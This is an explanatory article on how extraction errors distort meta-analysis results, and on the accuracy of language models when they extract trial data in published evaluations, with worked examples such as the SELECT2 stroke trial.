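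Reversing the sign of the difference has the same effect. Dropping the minus sign from only one mean, which *How to interpret a meta-analysis?* lists as a common mistake, can cause a larger error. Suppose scores fell by 6 points in one group and by 4 in the other. The difference is −6 − (−4) = −2. Without the first minus sign, it becomes 6 − (−4) = 10, which is five times as large and in the wrong direction.

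An effect can also have the wrong sign when every extracted number matches the paper, because a high score means better health on some scales and worse health on others. Standardising the results does not correct this, so Cochrane requires reviewers to make all the scales run in the same direction before combining them.

A wrong time point can make the estimate too high or too low. For example, extracting the last measurement makes a treatment look weaker if its benefit fades, as does extracting the first if the benefit builds slowly. The standard deviation and group sizes are often similar at both times, so the study's weight and confidence interval still look normal.

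In a fixed-effect analysis, omitting a trial reduces the total weight. If the trials are equally weighted, leaving out one of five makes the confidence interval 12% wider. This loss of precision is the main harm if trials go missing for reasons unrelated to their results. But results can affect how easy a trial is to extract. A reviewer can calculate a standard error from an exact P value, but not from a paper that reports only that the difference was "not significant". Skipping the difficult papers may therefore exclude more null results than positive ones, which would bias the estimate towards an effect.

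Counting people twice gives a trial too much weight. *Inflated effect estimates for vitamin D supplementation* describes a meta-analysis that double-counted a placebo group and miscalculated effect sizes. Correcting both errors made the pooled effect much smaller and no longer statistically significant.

Wrong group sizes usually matter less than standard errors mistaken for standard deviations. Entering the 60 people randomised to each arm of the sleep trial, instead of the 52 and 55 measured, would raise the trial's weight by about 13%. Entering its standard errors as standard deviations would multiply the weight by more than 50.

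### When errors average out

Random errors push results up in some trials and down in others. If each of five equally weighted trials is off by 1 point in a random direction, the pooled estimate will typically be off by 1/√5, or 0.45 points. With 100 such trials, it will typically be off by 0.1 points. Random errors also add to the scatter between trials, which a random-effects model counts as real variation in the treatment's effect.

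Systematic errors all go in the same direction. If the value extracted from every trial is 1 too high, the pooled estimate is also 1 too high, whether there are five trials or 500. Adding trials makes this worse in one respect, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) makes the same distinction for labels that models assign to text, where random error hides real relationships and systematic error can mislead even in large samples.

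Evidence from psychology on human errors is fairly reassuring. Maassen, van Assen and colleagues (2020), in *Reproducibility of individual effect sizes in meta-analyses in psychology*, recalculated 500 effect sizes from 33 meta-analyses. The recalculated values were larger than the published ones in 162 cases and smaller in 165. Recalculation noticeably changed the pooled effect, its interval or τ² in 13 of the 33 meta-analyses, but never the statistical significance of the pooled effect. However, the method was lenient, because the team kept the published value when a paper lacked the necessary information and chose the value closest to the published one when several were possible.

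Errors can occur at random across trials and still bias the pooled result in one direction. Recording a standard error as a standard deviation always moves an SMD away from zero. If a treatment works, each of these errors exaggerates the benefit, and adding more trials will not cancel the bias. By contrast, if extractors swap the arms in a random 10% of trials, the pooled effect will be 20% too small on average, because each swap reverses the sign of a trial's result.

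Averaging also fails when one trial has most of the weight. In the five-trial example, the first four trials together have less than 4% of the weight after the error, so they can't offset the fifth.

An error repeated across a whole review can have a small or large effect on the pooled result, depending on where it enters the formula. In *Extracting standard error from the 95% confidence interval of a survival*, Ello, Lübbeke and Combescure (2026) simulated thousands of meta-analyses, each pooling survival rates from ten studies. Making the same wrong assumption about how all ten papers had calculated their confidence intervals shifted the pooled survival rate by up to about 4% of its true value in one of the worse settings, with 30 people per study. In another, the pooled standard error was off by up to 20%.

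The estimate was less distorted because the error changed all the weights in a similar way, as in the third row of the table. The damage was also smaller in random-effects analyses, where each weight depends partly on the variation between studies. But the simulation covered only errors in the standard error. A rule that picks the wrong result from every paper, such as "always take the last time point", changes the effects themselves, and weighting does not correct for that.

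### From accurate values to a reliable review

If a model extracts each value with 99% accuracy and errors are independent, the chance that all 30 values in the five-trial example are right is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. About one such review in four would contain at least one wrong number. With 20 trials and 120 values, the chance that every value is right falls to 30%. For a 95% chance that all 30 values are right, the error rate could be no higher than about 0.17% per value.

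Errors are seldom independent. Someone who overlooks a footnote about standard errors will get both arms of a trial wrong. If errors always came in such pairs, a 1% error rate would leave 86% of 30-value tables clean, but each faulty table would contain more errors. Maassen and colleagues found that errors clustered strongly. They estimated a 54% chance of reproducing the effect size in a meta-analysis of one study and a 17% chance of reproducing all the effect sizes in a meta-analysis of five. If studies were independent, the second figure would be under 5%.

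A table of extracted data can contain errors and still lead to the correct conclusion. Mathes and colleagues found that the pooled relative risks in the hip surgery reviews differed by only 0.01 to 0.05, despite the many deviations. By contrast, 70% of the meta-analyses in which Gøtzsche's team found a faulty trial also had an error in the pooled effect.

Suppose two models each get 28 of the 30 values right. One records 99 people instead of 100 in both arms of the fifth trial, and the pooled result stays at 0.40 (−0.84 to 1.64) to two decimal places. The other enters the standard errors as standard deviations, which changes the pooled result to 1.92 (1.65 to 2.19). Both models would get the same score if they were scored on the share of values they got right.

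Testers can check whether extraction errors change a pooled result by running the meta-analysis twice, once with the extracted data and once with the reference standard, and comparing the estimates and intervals. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026), a case study on growing two crops together, does this by refitting the original regression to each model's data. Testers should also compare each trial's effect and weight, because opposite errors can cancel out in one pooled result but not in another.

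The comparison should also include the certainty rating. Many reviewers use a system called GRADE to rate how far readers can trust a pooled estimate, from very low to high. They lower the rating when the interval is wide or the trials disagree. In the five-trial example, the correct interval is wide enough to justify a lower rating, but the wrong value makes the interval look precise, so reviewers could place more confidence in a result that is nearly five times too large. An error can also lower the rating without changing the estimate much, by making consistent trials appear to disagree.

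How much a change matters depends on the review. Moving the estimate by 0.1 makes no practical difference when the interval runs from −0.84 to 1.64. But if the lower limit is 0.05 and a guideline panel wants to know whether the treatment works at all, the same shift could reverse its recommendation.

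## Error rates for language models in tests against human-extracted data

Most of the evidence on how often language models make such mistakes comes from retrospective tests, in which a model extracts data from the papers in a finished review. These tests take little work because people have already extracted the data, and researchers have run many of them. Reported accuracy ranges from under 3% for some fields to 100% for others.

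All the models tested below date from 2025 or earlier. Developers have since released stronger ones, so the best models now may have lower error rates.

### Statistical outcome data

*Automatically Extracting Numerical Results from Randomized Controlled Trials with Large Language Models* (Yun, 2024) tested seven models on reports of randomised trials, asking for the numerical results for a particular treatment, comparison and outcome. The models did poorly when the outcome was complex or when they had to infer the count from other information. Those models are now outdated, but outcome data remained the weak point in later tests.

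In April 2025, Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is "good enough"?*, tested three models on 58 randomised trials from six meta-analyses on hypertension, diabetes and orthopaedics: GPT-4o-mini (a small, cheap OpenAI model), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok-3. They extracted their own reference standard from the trial papers rather than relying on the published tables, kept only the measurements that the meta-analyses had used, and had two people check the result.

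For statistical results, sensitivity ranged from 21% to 76%, depending on the model and the prompt. The values the models did extract were usually correct. Grok-3 had the highest positive predictive value for these fields, at 93.9%, so about one in 16 of the values it extracted was wrong.

Customising the prompts raised sensitivity by an average of 14.8% across all types of field and lowered positive predictive value by 0.8%. Merging the output of all three models raised sensitivity by 5.9%, and asking a model to review its own first answer raised it by 1.8%. The generic prompt asked for relevant outcomes without naming them, while the customised prompts listed them. The one for bone disease, for example, named bone density at three sites and four markers of bone turnover. Some of the omissions under the generic prompt therefore probably occurred because it was vague. Review teams know which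 outcomes they need, so the customised results better indicate how the models would perform in practice, but no combination of model and prompt exceeded 76% sensitivity for statistical results.

In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 36 studies behind five questions in a Japanese sepsis guideline. They ran the models in May and June 2024, and people finished judging the output in January 2026, so the models are older than the publication date suggests. Each run covered 208 cells of outcome data, such as deaths, and 504 cells of background information.

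Claude 3 Sonnet filled in 80.7% of the outcome cells without error, GPT-4o 64.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 27.8%. The intervals are wide (66% to 96% for Claude) because the results varied widely. Telling the model to find problems in its answer and improve it raised Gemini's score to 63.0%, but Oami and colleagues found only modest gains from prompting overall. When they repeated the extraction twice with the same prompts, only 45% to 66% of the outcome answers, depending on the model, agreed across the three runs.

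Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues (2025), in *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*, built a system that extracts data from PDFs into a table without human involvement. They used a published review of talking therapy for insomnia, for which people had already extracted data from 290 trials. GPT-4o turned the review's protocol and extraction manual into a description of each field, then refined the descriptions using a few trials and their correct answers. It could use at most five trials at a time because of limits on input length. On other trials from the same review, the system got 72.3% of the fields right.

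The team then tested the system on trials that came from an updated search and had not been used to write the descriptions. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 61.6%. With the same prompts, o3, a newer OpenAI model from April 2025, reached 75.3%. It got 74.2% of the numeric fields right and 81.7% of the text fields, such as countries and drug names.

That test had only five trials. Kataoka and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.34 percentage points for o3's accuracy, which measures how much the score varied between ten versions of the prompts on the same five papers. The score could have changed much more with five different papers.

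### Descriptive fields and judgements

Descriptive fields are usually easier to extract than outcome data. In the sepsis test, the three models filled in 81.6% to 92.4% of the background cells without error, but the marking exaggerates the gap with outcome data. Oami and colleagues counted a background cell as error-free if roughly 80% of its information was right, while the numbers in an outcome cell all had to be correct. In the test by Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, sensitivity for study information ranged from 52% to 84%. The models had little trouble with titles and dates, but they often picked up only some of the details about participants, which are scattered through the text of papers.

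The review of disease models by Cinar and colleagues covers far more papers than any of these tests, but it has no statistical outcome data. Across 21 fields in 536 papers, GPT-4.1 scored 77.95% and GPT-5.0 scored 81.67%. Scores for single fields ranged from 32.4% to 100%. The 100% was for whether the paper stated its disease model's purpose. The correct answer was "yes" for all 536 papers, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored the same. GPT-5.0 scored 93.5% on whether a disease model applied to a particular region, but only 37.4% on classifying the authors' disciplines in detail.

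The human reviewers in that project worked in pairs and agreed 74% of the time before a third person settled their differences. GPT-5.0's higher score doesn't show that it was more accurate than the reviewers, because 74% is only how often they agreed with each other. If the third person always accepted one of the two answers, both reviewers would match the final table 74% of the time, and one of them would match it the other 26%. The average reviewer would then score 74 + 13 = 87%, which is better than GPT-5.0. The reviewers had an advantage because their own answers went into the final table, but the model also had one because it could earn partial credit.

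Newer models can score much lower on harder fields. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI*, published in May 2026, describes a test on 91 papers about AI for brain scans, with 22 fields per paper. Gemini 3 Pro matched the experts' answers exactly in 56.4% of cases, Perplexity's Sonar Pro in 52.1%, Claude Opus 4.5 in 51.3% and GPT-5.2 in 46.5%. Accuracy was between 88.9% and 92.9% for simple categories, but between 2.7% and 15.5% for fields that required clinical judgement or information from several sections.

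In health research, Mahmoudi, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Assessment of Large Language Models’ (ChatGPT) Performance in Data Extraction*, asked GPT-4 in early 2024 for six items from each of ten COVID-19 papers. After seven rounds of prompt changes, the model got 28 of 30 answers right about the study setting but only 15 of 30 about how each paper modelled people's behaviour. The UK Health Security Agency tested Llama 3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 24 public health studies that ranged from trials to interviews. Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, rated 42% of Llama's 173 answers as accurate. The model named the study's objective accurately in 19 of 24 papers, but the outcomes in only one. The agency's software gave the model selected chunks of each paper rather than the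 whole text, which may have hidden some of the answers.

Several teams have tested Elicit, a commercial research assistant that runs language models on papers users upload. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) compared it with GPT-4o in July 2024 on 30 papers from three medical reviews. Both tools had an overall sensitivity of about 90%. On the review-specific field, which concerned each review's primary outcome, Elicit scored 77% and GPT-4o 80%.

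*Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, by Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues, tested Elicit on seven reviews outside medicine, in ecology and other life sciences. Elicit's answers matched the human data 86.6% of the time in the main test. Two people had also extracted the data afresh for 26 of the fields. On the same papers, they disagreed with each other on 1.9% of values, and Elicit disagreed with the human reference standard on 10.6%. Most of these fields were simple questions about reporting, such as whether a paper had a conflict-of-interest statement. The team did not test extraction of the numbers needed for effect sizes.

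The best result for a model comes from fields where experts themselves disagree. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), seven specialists read 24 papers on whether a virus causes breast cancer, with three specialists reading each paper. The researchers then added each model's answers to the experts' answers and checked whether the average agreement fell. It did not fall with GPT-5 or its smaller version, GPT-5 Nano, but it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which both tended to judge the evidence more leniently than the experts did.

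This method favours the models. Three experts form three pairs, and adding a model creates three more, so half of the new average comes from the original human pairs. A test on 24 papers could also miss a modest difference. On multiple-choice questions, however, adding GPT-5 raised the agreement, so its answers were probably close to those of most of the experts. Most of the questions concerned relevance, reliability or the strength of evidence rather than numerical results.

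| Test | Models and date | Papers | Outcome data or other numbers | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Mathrani and Susnjak | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3; run April 2025 | 58 | 21–76% (sensitivity) | 52–84% (sensitivity) |
| Oami and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro; run May–June 2024 | 36 | 28–81% | 82–92% |
| Kataoka and colleagues, updated search | o3; April 2025 version | 5 | 74% | 82% |
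| Helms Andersen and colleagues | Elicit, GPT-4o; run July 2024 | 30 | 77–80% (sensitivity) | 90–100% (sensitivity) |
| Cinar and colleagues | GPT-4.1, GPT-5.0; published August 2026 | 536 | Not tested | 78–82% |
| Lagisz and colleagues | Elicit; before its May 2025 upgrade | 56 | Effect sizes not tested | 87% |
| *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* | Gemini 3 Pro, Sonar Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2; published May 2026 | 91 | No separate figure | 47–56% (all fields) |

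### Missing values and wrong values

A model can make an error by leaving a cell blank or by entering a wrong value. In the test by Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 88% of errors were blanks and 10% were wrong values. In one case, a model gave the size of a control group as 32 when it was 17. In the sepsis test, missing values made up 73% to 93% of the errors in outcome data. The 2019 trial of extraction methods showed that people working alone also tend to leave things out.

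Kataoka and colleagues' system, by contrast, gave wrong values more often than it left fields blank. Of the numeric fields that needed a value, it filled 92.9% with o3 and got 73.0% right, so it left about 7% blank and got about 20% wrong. With GPT-4o, it left about 8% blank and got about 31% wrong. Some of the values marked wrong may have been harmless, because numbers had to match exactly. Others were impossible to get right, because the original reviewers had obtained some of their data directly from the trials' authors.

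The procedure also affects which kind of error a model makes. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak told their models not to infer or estimate, which encourages them to leave fields blank. Kataoka's team tried a method that asked GPT-4o for four fields at a time and then asked again about any it had left empty. On the insomnia trials, sensitivity stayed at about 73%, but specificity, the share of should-be-empty fields that the model left empty, fell from 70.4% to 2.8% because the model nearly always gave an answer when asked again.

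In most tests, models rarely invented an answer entirely. Simmons and colleagues found two inventions in 173 answers. In the sepsis test, fabricated values accounted for 4% to 10% of the errors in outcome data, depending on the model. GPT-5 produced no inventions or distortions in 75 long answers about the specialists' papers on breast cancer, and GPT-5 Nano produced seven. GPT-5 omitted 67 points that the experts had made, but added 62 others that the papers supported. Counting only the omissions would have made it look much less thorough than the experts.

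More often, the wrong value is a real number from the wrong place in the paper, such as another group or time point.

A blank is safer than a wrong number only if someone goes back to the paper to fill it. That takes work, because a blank looks the same whether the model missed a value or the authors never reported it.

### Why reported accuracy varies so much

A model's average score depends on the mix of simple and difficult fields in the test. Suppose a model gets 90% of simple fields right and 10% of difficult ones, roughly as in the neuroimaging test. It will score 74% if 80% of the fields are simple, but 26% if only 20% are. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a broad review from March 2026, gives summary figures of 80% for single models, 82% for clinical studies and 72% for social science. Such figures are little help to a team with its own list of fields.

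Tables and figures make extraction harder, and many tests avoid them. Lagisz and colleagues left out effect sizes because their Elicit subscription could not extract data from tables or figures. Helms Andersen's team gave full marks when the only missing values were ones that people had read off a graph. Both teams excluded scanned papers that the software could not read, and Oami's team excluded scans too poor to convert into text. In practice, reviewers have to deal with such papers, particularly when their reviews include old trials.

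Marking schemes can change a score by tens of percentage points. Helms Andersen and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was missing one data point, because a human extractor would have recorded that value anyway. This makes sense only when the tool works alongside a person. If such answers are marked wrong, the scores on the review-specific field fall from 77% to 73% for Elicit and from 80% to 70% for GPT-4o. Simmons and colleagues counted answers as usable even if they contained errors that a human reviewer might reasonably make. By that standard, 68% of Llama's answers were usable, while 42% were accurate.

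A model's apparent accuracy can depend on which figure a reader uses. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) compared Elicit with a human reviewer on 20 randomised trials. Only 4.3% of Elicit's answers deviated from the reviewer's, but another 45.7% were only partly equal, and for treatment effects that share was 95%. Exact matching, by contrast, can understate accuracy. In the neuroimaging test, all four models scored 0% on the main performance measure because they expressed their answers in a different form from the reference standard.

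Fields that should stay empty also affect the average. Asking GPT-4o about blank fields a second time was the least accurate of four methods on the insomnia trials, at 54.9%. Kataoka's team then used this method on ten psoriasis trials with few missing values, where it scored 96.3%, compared with 84.4% for extracting all the fields at once. The method fills almost every cell, so it does well when almost every cell has an answer. The psoriasis result alone therefore doesn't show how often it fills cells that should be empty.

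The psoriasis result is also weaker because the team changed its method after seeing what the first one had missed on those ten trials. Mahmoudi and colleagues likewise rewrote their prompts seven times while checking the answers on the same ten papers, and accuracy rose from 43.3% to 71.7%. Some of that gain is real, because clearer instructions help, but some may only reflect instructions that suit those ten papers, a risk the team acknowledges.

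Lagisz and colleagues measured how well such gains carry over to new papers. They revised each prompt up to five times on eight papers and kept the 70 prompts, out of 90, that got at least seven papers right. On eight new papers, only 48 of the 70 reached that standard again. A prompt with a true accuracy of 85% will get at least seven of eight papers right about two-thirds of the time, so luck alone could put many prompts above or below that standard, and the 22 that fell short were not necessarily bad. Eight papers are too few to certify a prompt.

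A model may also do better on papers that it saw in training, though the evidence so far does not suggest a large effect. In the sepsis test, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet scored slightly higher on outcome data from paywalled papers than from open-access ones, the opposite of what we would expect if memorisation helped. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored higher on the open-access papers, and the uncertainty intervals were wide for all three models. The models may also have seen results from paywalled papers in training, since a copy of the paper or a review that tabulates its results may be freely available elsewhere.

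Publication dates offer a cleaner test of memorisation. The insomnia review came out in January 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so GPT-4o could not have memorised the finished table, though it could still have seen the trials themselves. Its drop from 72.3% to 61.6% on the updated search would be expected if familiarity with the trials had helped, but it would also be expected if the prompts were tuned to the older trials or the five papers happened to be harder.

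### What the scores can tell a review team

Retrospective tests can show which fields models tend to get wrong. They can also show whether a newer model is better, provided that the papers, prompts and marking stay the same. Replacing GPT-4o with o3 raised accuracy by 13.7 percentage points on the updated insomnia search. GPT-5.0 scored 3.7 points higher than GPT-4.1 on the disease-model papers, though it was slightly worse at classifying a paper's main purpose (70.0% compared with 72.6%).

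An upgrade can also make little difference or even reduce accuracy. In May 2025, Elicit switched all its users to a "high accuracy" mode. When Lagisz and colleagues repeated their test in June, accuracy had fallen from 86.6% to 82.1%. The drop was just short of statistical significance, but there was no sign of improvement. A team that tested its prompts before the switch could not have assumed that the results still held.

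Comparing scores from different tests is a poor way to measure progress. The late-2025 models in the neuroimaging test scored lower than the mid-2024 tools in the study by Helms Andersen and colleagues, but the two tests used different papers, fields and marking schemes, so the lower scores don't show that models got worse.

Predicting how a model will do in a new review is harder still. Many tests use few papers, and the large number of values can hide this. For example, *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro* (Vivekanantha and colleagues, 2026) covers 48 fields per paper but only eight papers, all about repeat knee ligament surgery in children. Values from one paper share its layout and quirks, so 384 values from eight papers are much weaker evidence than 384 values from 384 papers.

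The researchers could also adjust their prompts against a completed table of answers, which a new review lacks. Lagisz and colleagues needed 231 rounds of extraction to develop their prompts, and 100 of those rounds were for fields that never reached the required accuracy. A team starting from scratch would have to extract data from some papers by hand to learn which fields it could trust the model with.

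In the sepsis test, Oami and colleagues wanted to know whether the models' errors would have changed the pooled estimates. They could not find out, even with every cell marked, because too many of the models' values were absent or inconsistent to build comparable meta-analyses.

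## How a correctly copied number becomes a wrong result

A trial report can contain dozens of results for the same outcome, because researchers measure people at several times, compare several groups and analyse the data in more than one way. Usually only one belongs in a given meta-analysis. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that automates most of a review, defines a number's "result identity" by five details: the comparison, the population, the outcome, the time point and the conditions of the analysis. If any of these is wrong, the number is wrong for the review, even if every digit matches the trial report.

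### Deaths in hospital or deaths by 90 days

SELECT2 randomly assigned people with large strokes to medical treatment alone or medical treatment plus thrombectomy, a procedure to remove a clot from an artery in the brain. Xie and colleagues had several AI systems extract data for a published review of such trials, *Endovascular thrombectomy in acute stroke with a large ischemic core*. The systems were meant to extract deaths from any cause at 90 days, but for SELECT2, OpenHands CLI, a general-purpose agent program running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, entered deaths in hospital.

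| | Thrombectomy | Medical treatment alone | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital (entered) | 42/178 (23.6%) | 44/174 (25.3%) | 0.93 (0.65 to 1.35) | 1.7 points |
| Deaths by 90 days (wanted) | 68/177 (38.4%) | 71/171 (41.5%) | 0.93 (0.72 to 1.20) | 3.1 points |

The two risk ratios are the same to two decimal places, so nobody would notice the error by looking at the trial's effect. The absolute benefit, however, is little more than half what it should be. Taken at face value, the wrong figures mean that doctors must treat 59 people to prevent one death, while the right ones mean 32. (Neither result rules out that thrombectomy makes no difference to deaths.)

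The error also changes the trial's weight. Reviewers pool risk ratios on a log scale, where the variance is:

1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/c − 1/n₂

Here a and c are the deaths in each group, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people. The variance is 0.035 for deaths in hospital and 0.017 for deaths by 90 days. Entering the hospital figures cuts the trial's weight in a fixed-effect analysis from 58 to 28, half what it should be.

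The risk ratio stayed the same by luck. If a treatment mainly prevented deaths after people went home, the hospital figures would leave out most of its benefit.

A program that searched the trial report for "42/178" would find it, and a system that requires a supporting quotation would get a genuine one. OpenHands carried the figures through to its final table, still labelled as 90-day mortality. Xie and colleagues point out that a working link to the source does not prove that the passage supports the value. To catch this error, a checker has to compare how the paper describes the number with what was meant to be extracted. A language model doing this check can also miss the error. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers swapped two columns and some rows in a table of extracted data and asked a model to check it. The model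 passed all 40 misplaced entries and cited page numbers for them.

### From single fields to complete records

Tan and D'Souza (February 2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, measured how well models keep such details together. They tested GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 52 papers in five fields, covering energy use in hotels, body measurements and eyesight, drought and plants, carbon storage and biodiversity, and compassion and burnout. The papers report associations between variables, such as correlations, regression coefficients and odds ratios. One expert had recorded 1,147 of these results by hand as the reference standard.

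The simplest queries require the model to return a single property of the study, such as its country. The most complex require complete records, each with a predictor, an outcome, the statistical method, any conditions and the effect size. In a hypothetical study of nurses, one record might be that compassion predicted burnout with a regression coefficient of −0.20 after adjustment for age. A record counts as correct only if every field matches and the model attributes it to the right paper.

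| What the model had to return | F1 |
|---|---|
| Country | 0.72 |
| Sample size | 0.70 |
| Study population | 0.35 |
| Population with country, sample size or both | 0.24 |
| All variables | 0.44 |
| Variables with their scales and units | 0.25 |
| Pairs of predictor and outcome | 0.26 |
| Pairs with the statistical method | 0.21 |
| Pairs with the method, conditions and effect size | 0.00 |

These scores are averages over both models and two ways of supplying the papers. When the models received all the papers in a field together instead of one at a time, the overall score fell from 0.35 to 0.18 for Qwen3-VL and from 0.28 to 0.24 for GPT-5.2.

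Scores fall from the top of the table to the bottom partly because each extra field is another chance to make a mistake. The wrong answers themselves are better evidence that models mix up results, and Tan and D'Souza found several recurring patterns in them.

In role reversal, the model swaps the predictor and the outcome. Exact swaps made up 688 of the 4,430 wrong answers (15.5%) to queries about pairs of variables. A swap doesn't affect a simple correlation, which is the same in both directions, but it changes the meaning of a regression coefficient. The equivalent error in a trial is swapping the arms. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro did this when extracting data from the cancer trial IPSOS, whose subgroup table it mostly got wrong in one pass. It swapped median survival times of 10.3 and 9.4 months in one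 subgroup and 10.2 and 8.4 months in another, which reversed the direction of the difference in both.

In binding drift, the model finds a real pair of variables but attaches a method, effect size or condition from another analysis in the same paper. Binding drift accounted for 518 of 2,403 wrong answers (21.6%) to the two most demanding queries. Suppose the paper on nurses also reports an unadjusted correlation of −0.35. A model that records −0.35 as the adjusted coefficient has copied a real number but mislabeled it, as OpenHands did with the hospital deaths.

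Compression occurs when a model returns only some of the results from a paper that reports many. Average sensitivity for complete records was 0.45 in papers with one to five results and 0.32 in papers with 31 or more. The models extracted nothing correctly from several of the papers with many results.

The abstract lists numeric misattribution, in which a number is assigned to the wrong variable or analysis, as a fourth pattern. This pattern overlaps with binding drift, and the error analysis doesn't count it separately. The analysis instead describes how small errors make totals wrong. The models scored 0.66 for extracting sample sizes, but were right only 20% of the time when counting the papers with more than 100 participants.

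The score of zero for complete records is doubtful. Sensitivity of 0.32 to 0.45 could give an F1 of 0.00 only if almost everything the models returned was wrong, so Tan and D'Souza may have used different scoring rules for the two figures. They also put the combined text for each field at about 20,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words per paper. Full articles are usually several times longer, so either that figure is wrong or the models didn't see all the text. The study is good evidence of the kinds of mistakes models make, but weaker evidence of how often they make them.

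### Other ways to take the wrong number

Newer models make similar mistakes with clinical studies. In *EviStreams*, Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 125 studies from reviews of oral cancer tests, antibiotics for jaw surgery, gum disease treatment and ibuprofen for children. The researchers then classified 1,003 disagreements with the human data in 52 of the studies, most of them chosen to cover the lowest-scoring fields. The models were at fault in 298 cases. In 138 of these, they left out a value or a whole row, and most of the other 160 involved the wrong arm, time point, group of patients, denominator or treatment schedule.

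Misattribution therefore made up about half of the real errors. In the April 2025 test by Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, most errors were values the model left blank. Wrong values may make up a growing share of errors as models leave fewer blanks, but the two tests used different papers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

**Intention-to-treat and per-protocol results.** An intention-to-treat analysis keeps everyone in the group to which they were randomly assigned, while a per-protocol analysis includes only those who followed the treatment as planned. If 24 of the 60 people assigned to the online sleep course recover, compared with 15 of the 60 in usual care, the risk ratio for recovery is 1.6. If the per-protocol analysis counts 22 of the 40 people who finished the course and 15 of the 58 who stuck to usual care, the risk ratio is 2.1. Part of that increase may reflect the kind of people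 who finish courses. *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes an automated review pipeline, lists confusing the two populations as a known failure, along with taking data from the wrong table and misidentifying the primary endpoint.

**Change scores and final values.** In the sleep trial, the average score at eight weeks was 10.2 in the course group and 13.1 in the usual-care group, a difference of 2.9 points in favour of the course. If the course group had started at 16 and the usual-care group at 18, their scores would have improved by 5.8 and 4.9 points, a difference of 0.9. A paper could correctly report both differences.

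Even when the groups start level, the two kinds of score have different standard deviations. If scores vary as much at the start as at the end, and the correlation between them is r, the standard deviation of the change is:

SD(change) = SD(final) × √(2 × (1 − r))

If the final standard deviation is 4.75 and the correlation between baseline and final scores is 0.8, the standard deviation of the change is 3.0. Dividing a 2.9-point difference by 3.0 instead of 4.75 gives a standardised mean difference of 0.97 instead of 0.61. An extractor who takes final values from some trials and change scores from others will make the trials appear to disagree.

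**Several reports of one trial.** Reports of the same trial may have different cut-off dates. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* describes a system that sends values to a person when the reports conflict, even if the model is confident.

Reviews that summarise the same trials can also mislead. *Current perspectives on endovascular therapy for large core ischemic stroke* gives the risk ratio for death in SELECT2 as 0.91 (0.71 to 1.18), but the 90-day counts give 0.93. The trial's researchers may have adjusted their ratio for other factors. The same column of the review's table contains risk ratios for two trials, a hazard ratio for a third and an adjusted hazard ratio for a fourth. Even if a model copied the column correctly, reviewers should not pool these numbers as one measure.

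Many tables have **nested headers**, where one heading covers several columns. For example, "8 weeks" might sit above "Course" and "Usual care", and "6 months" above another pair with the same names. If software loses the top row during conversion, the model receives two columns called "Course" with nothing to show which is which. *Extraction of tabulated statistical results with tableParser* (2026) includes a PDF table that its software misread because the first header row had joined cells. The software also could not extract captions or footnotes from PDFs.

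Farm experiments have even more complicated tables. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* concerns intercropping, which means growing two crops together. The main outcome divides each crop's yield in the mixture by its yield when grown alone, then adds the two ratios. In an invented trial without fertiliser, barley yields 3 tonnes per hectare in the mixture and 4 alone, and peas yield 1 and 2. The result is 3/4 + 1/2 = 1.25, so growing the crops separately would take 25% more land to produce the same yields. If the model instead copies the yield of fertilised barley grown alone, say 6 tonnes, the result is 3/6 + 1/2 = 1.00, and the mixture appears to have no advantage.

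The researchers tested six open-weight models on 90 such papers. The best combination of model and method had an average F1 of 0.577. The data that all six models extracted with a single direct prompt reproduced the original finding that mixtures do better when the two crops grow at different times, but most of the estimated effects were too large.

**Results in figures.** Some papers report an outcome only in a graph. *PlotPick* (Carstensen, 2026) tested nine models on 300 computer-generated charts, and they scored between 79.1% (Mistral Large 3) and 96.0% (Gemini 3 Flash). A number counted as correct if it was within 5% of a true value, even if the model assigned it to the wrong group or time point. A model that read every bar accurately but swapped the two arms could therefore score 100%. Carstensen did not test figures from biomedical papers.

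*A low-cost LLM method to extract lifespan curves from published articles* (Debonneuil, 2026) compared a model's readings of published survival curves with the original data on mice, voles, flies and worms. The results were encouraging, with the curves off by about 2% of the plot area on average. People also make errors when they read figures. In a study that Carstensen cites, two people using digitising software on figures from randomised trials agreed with the trial authors' data only 75% and 73% of the time.

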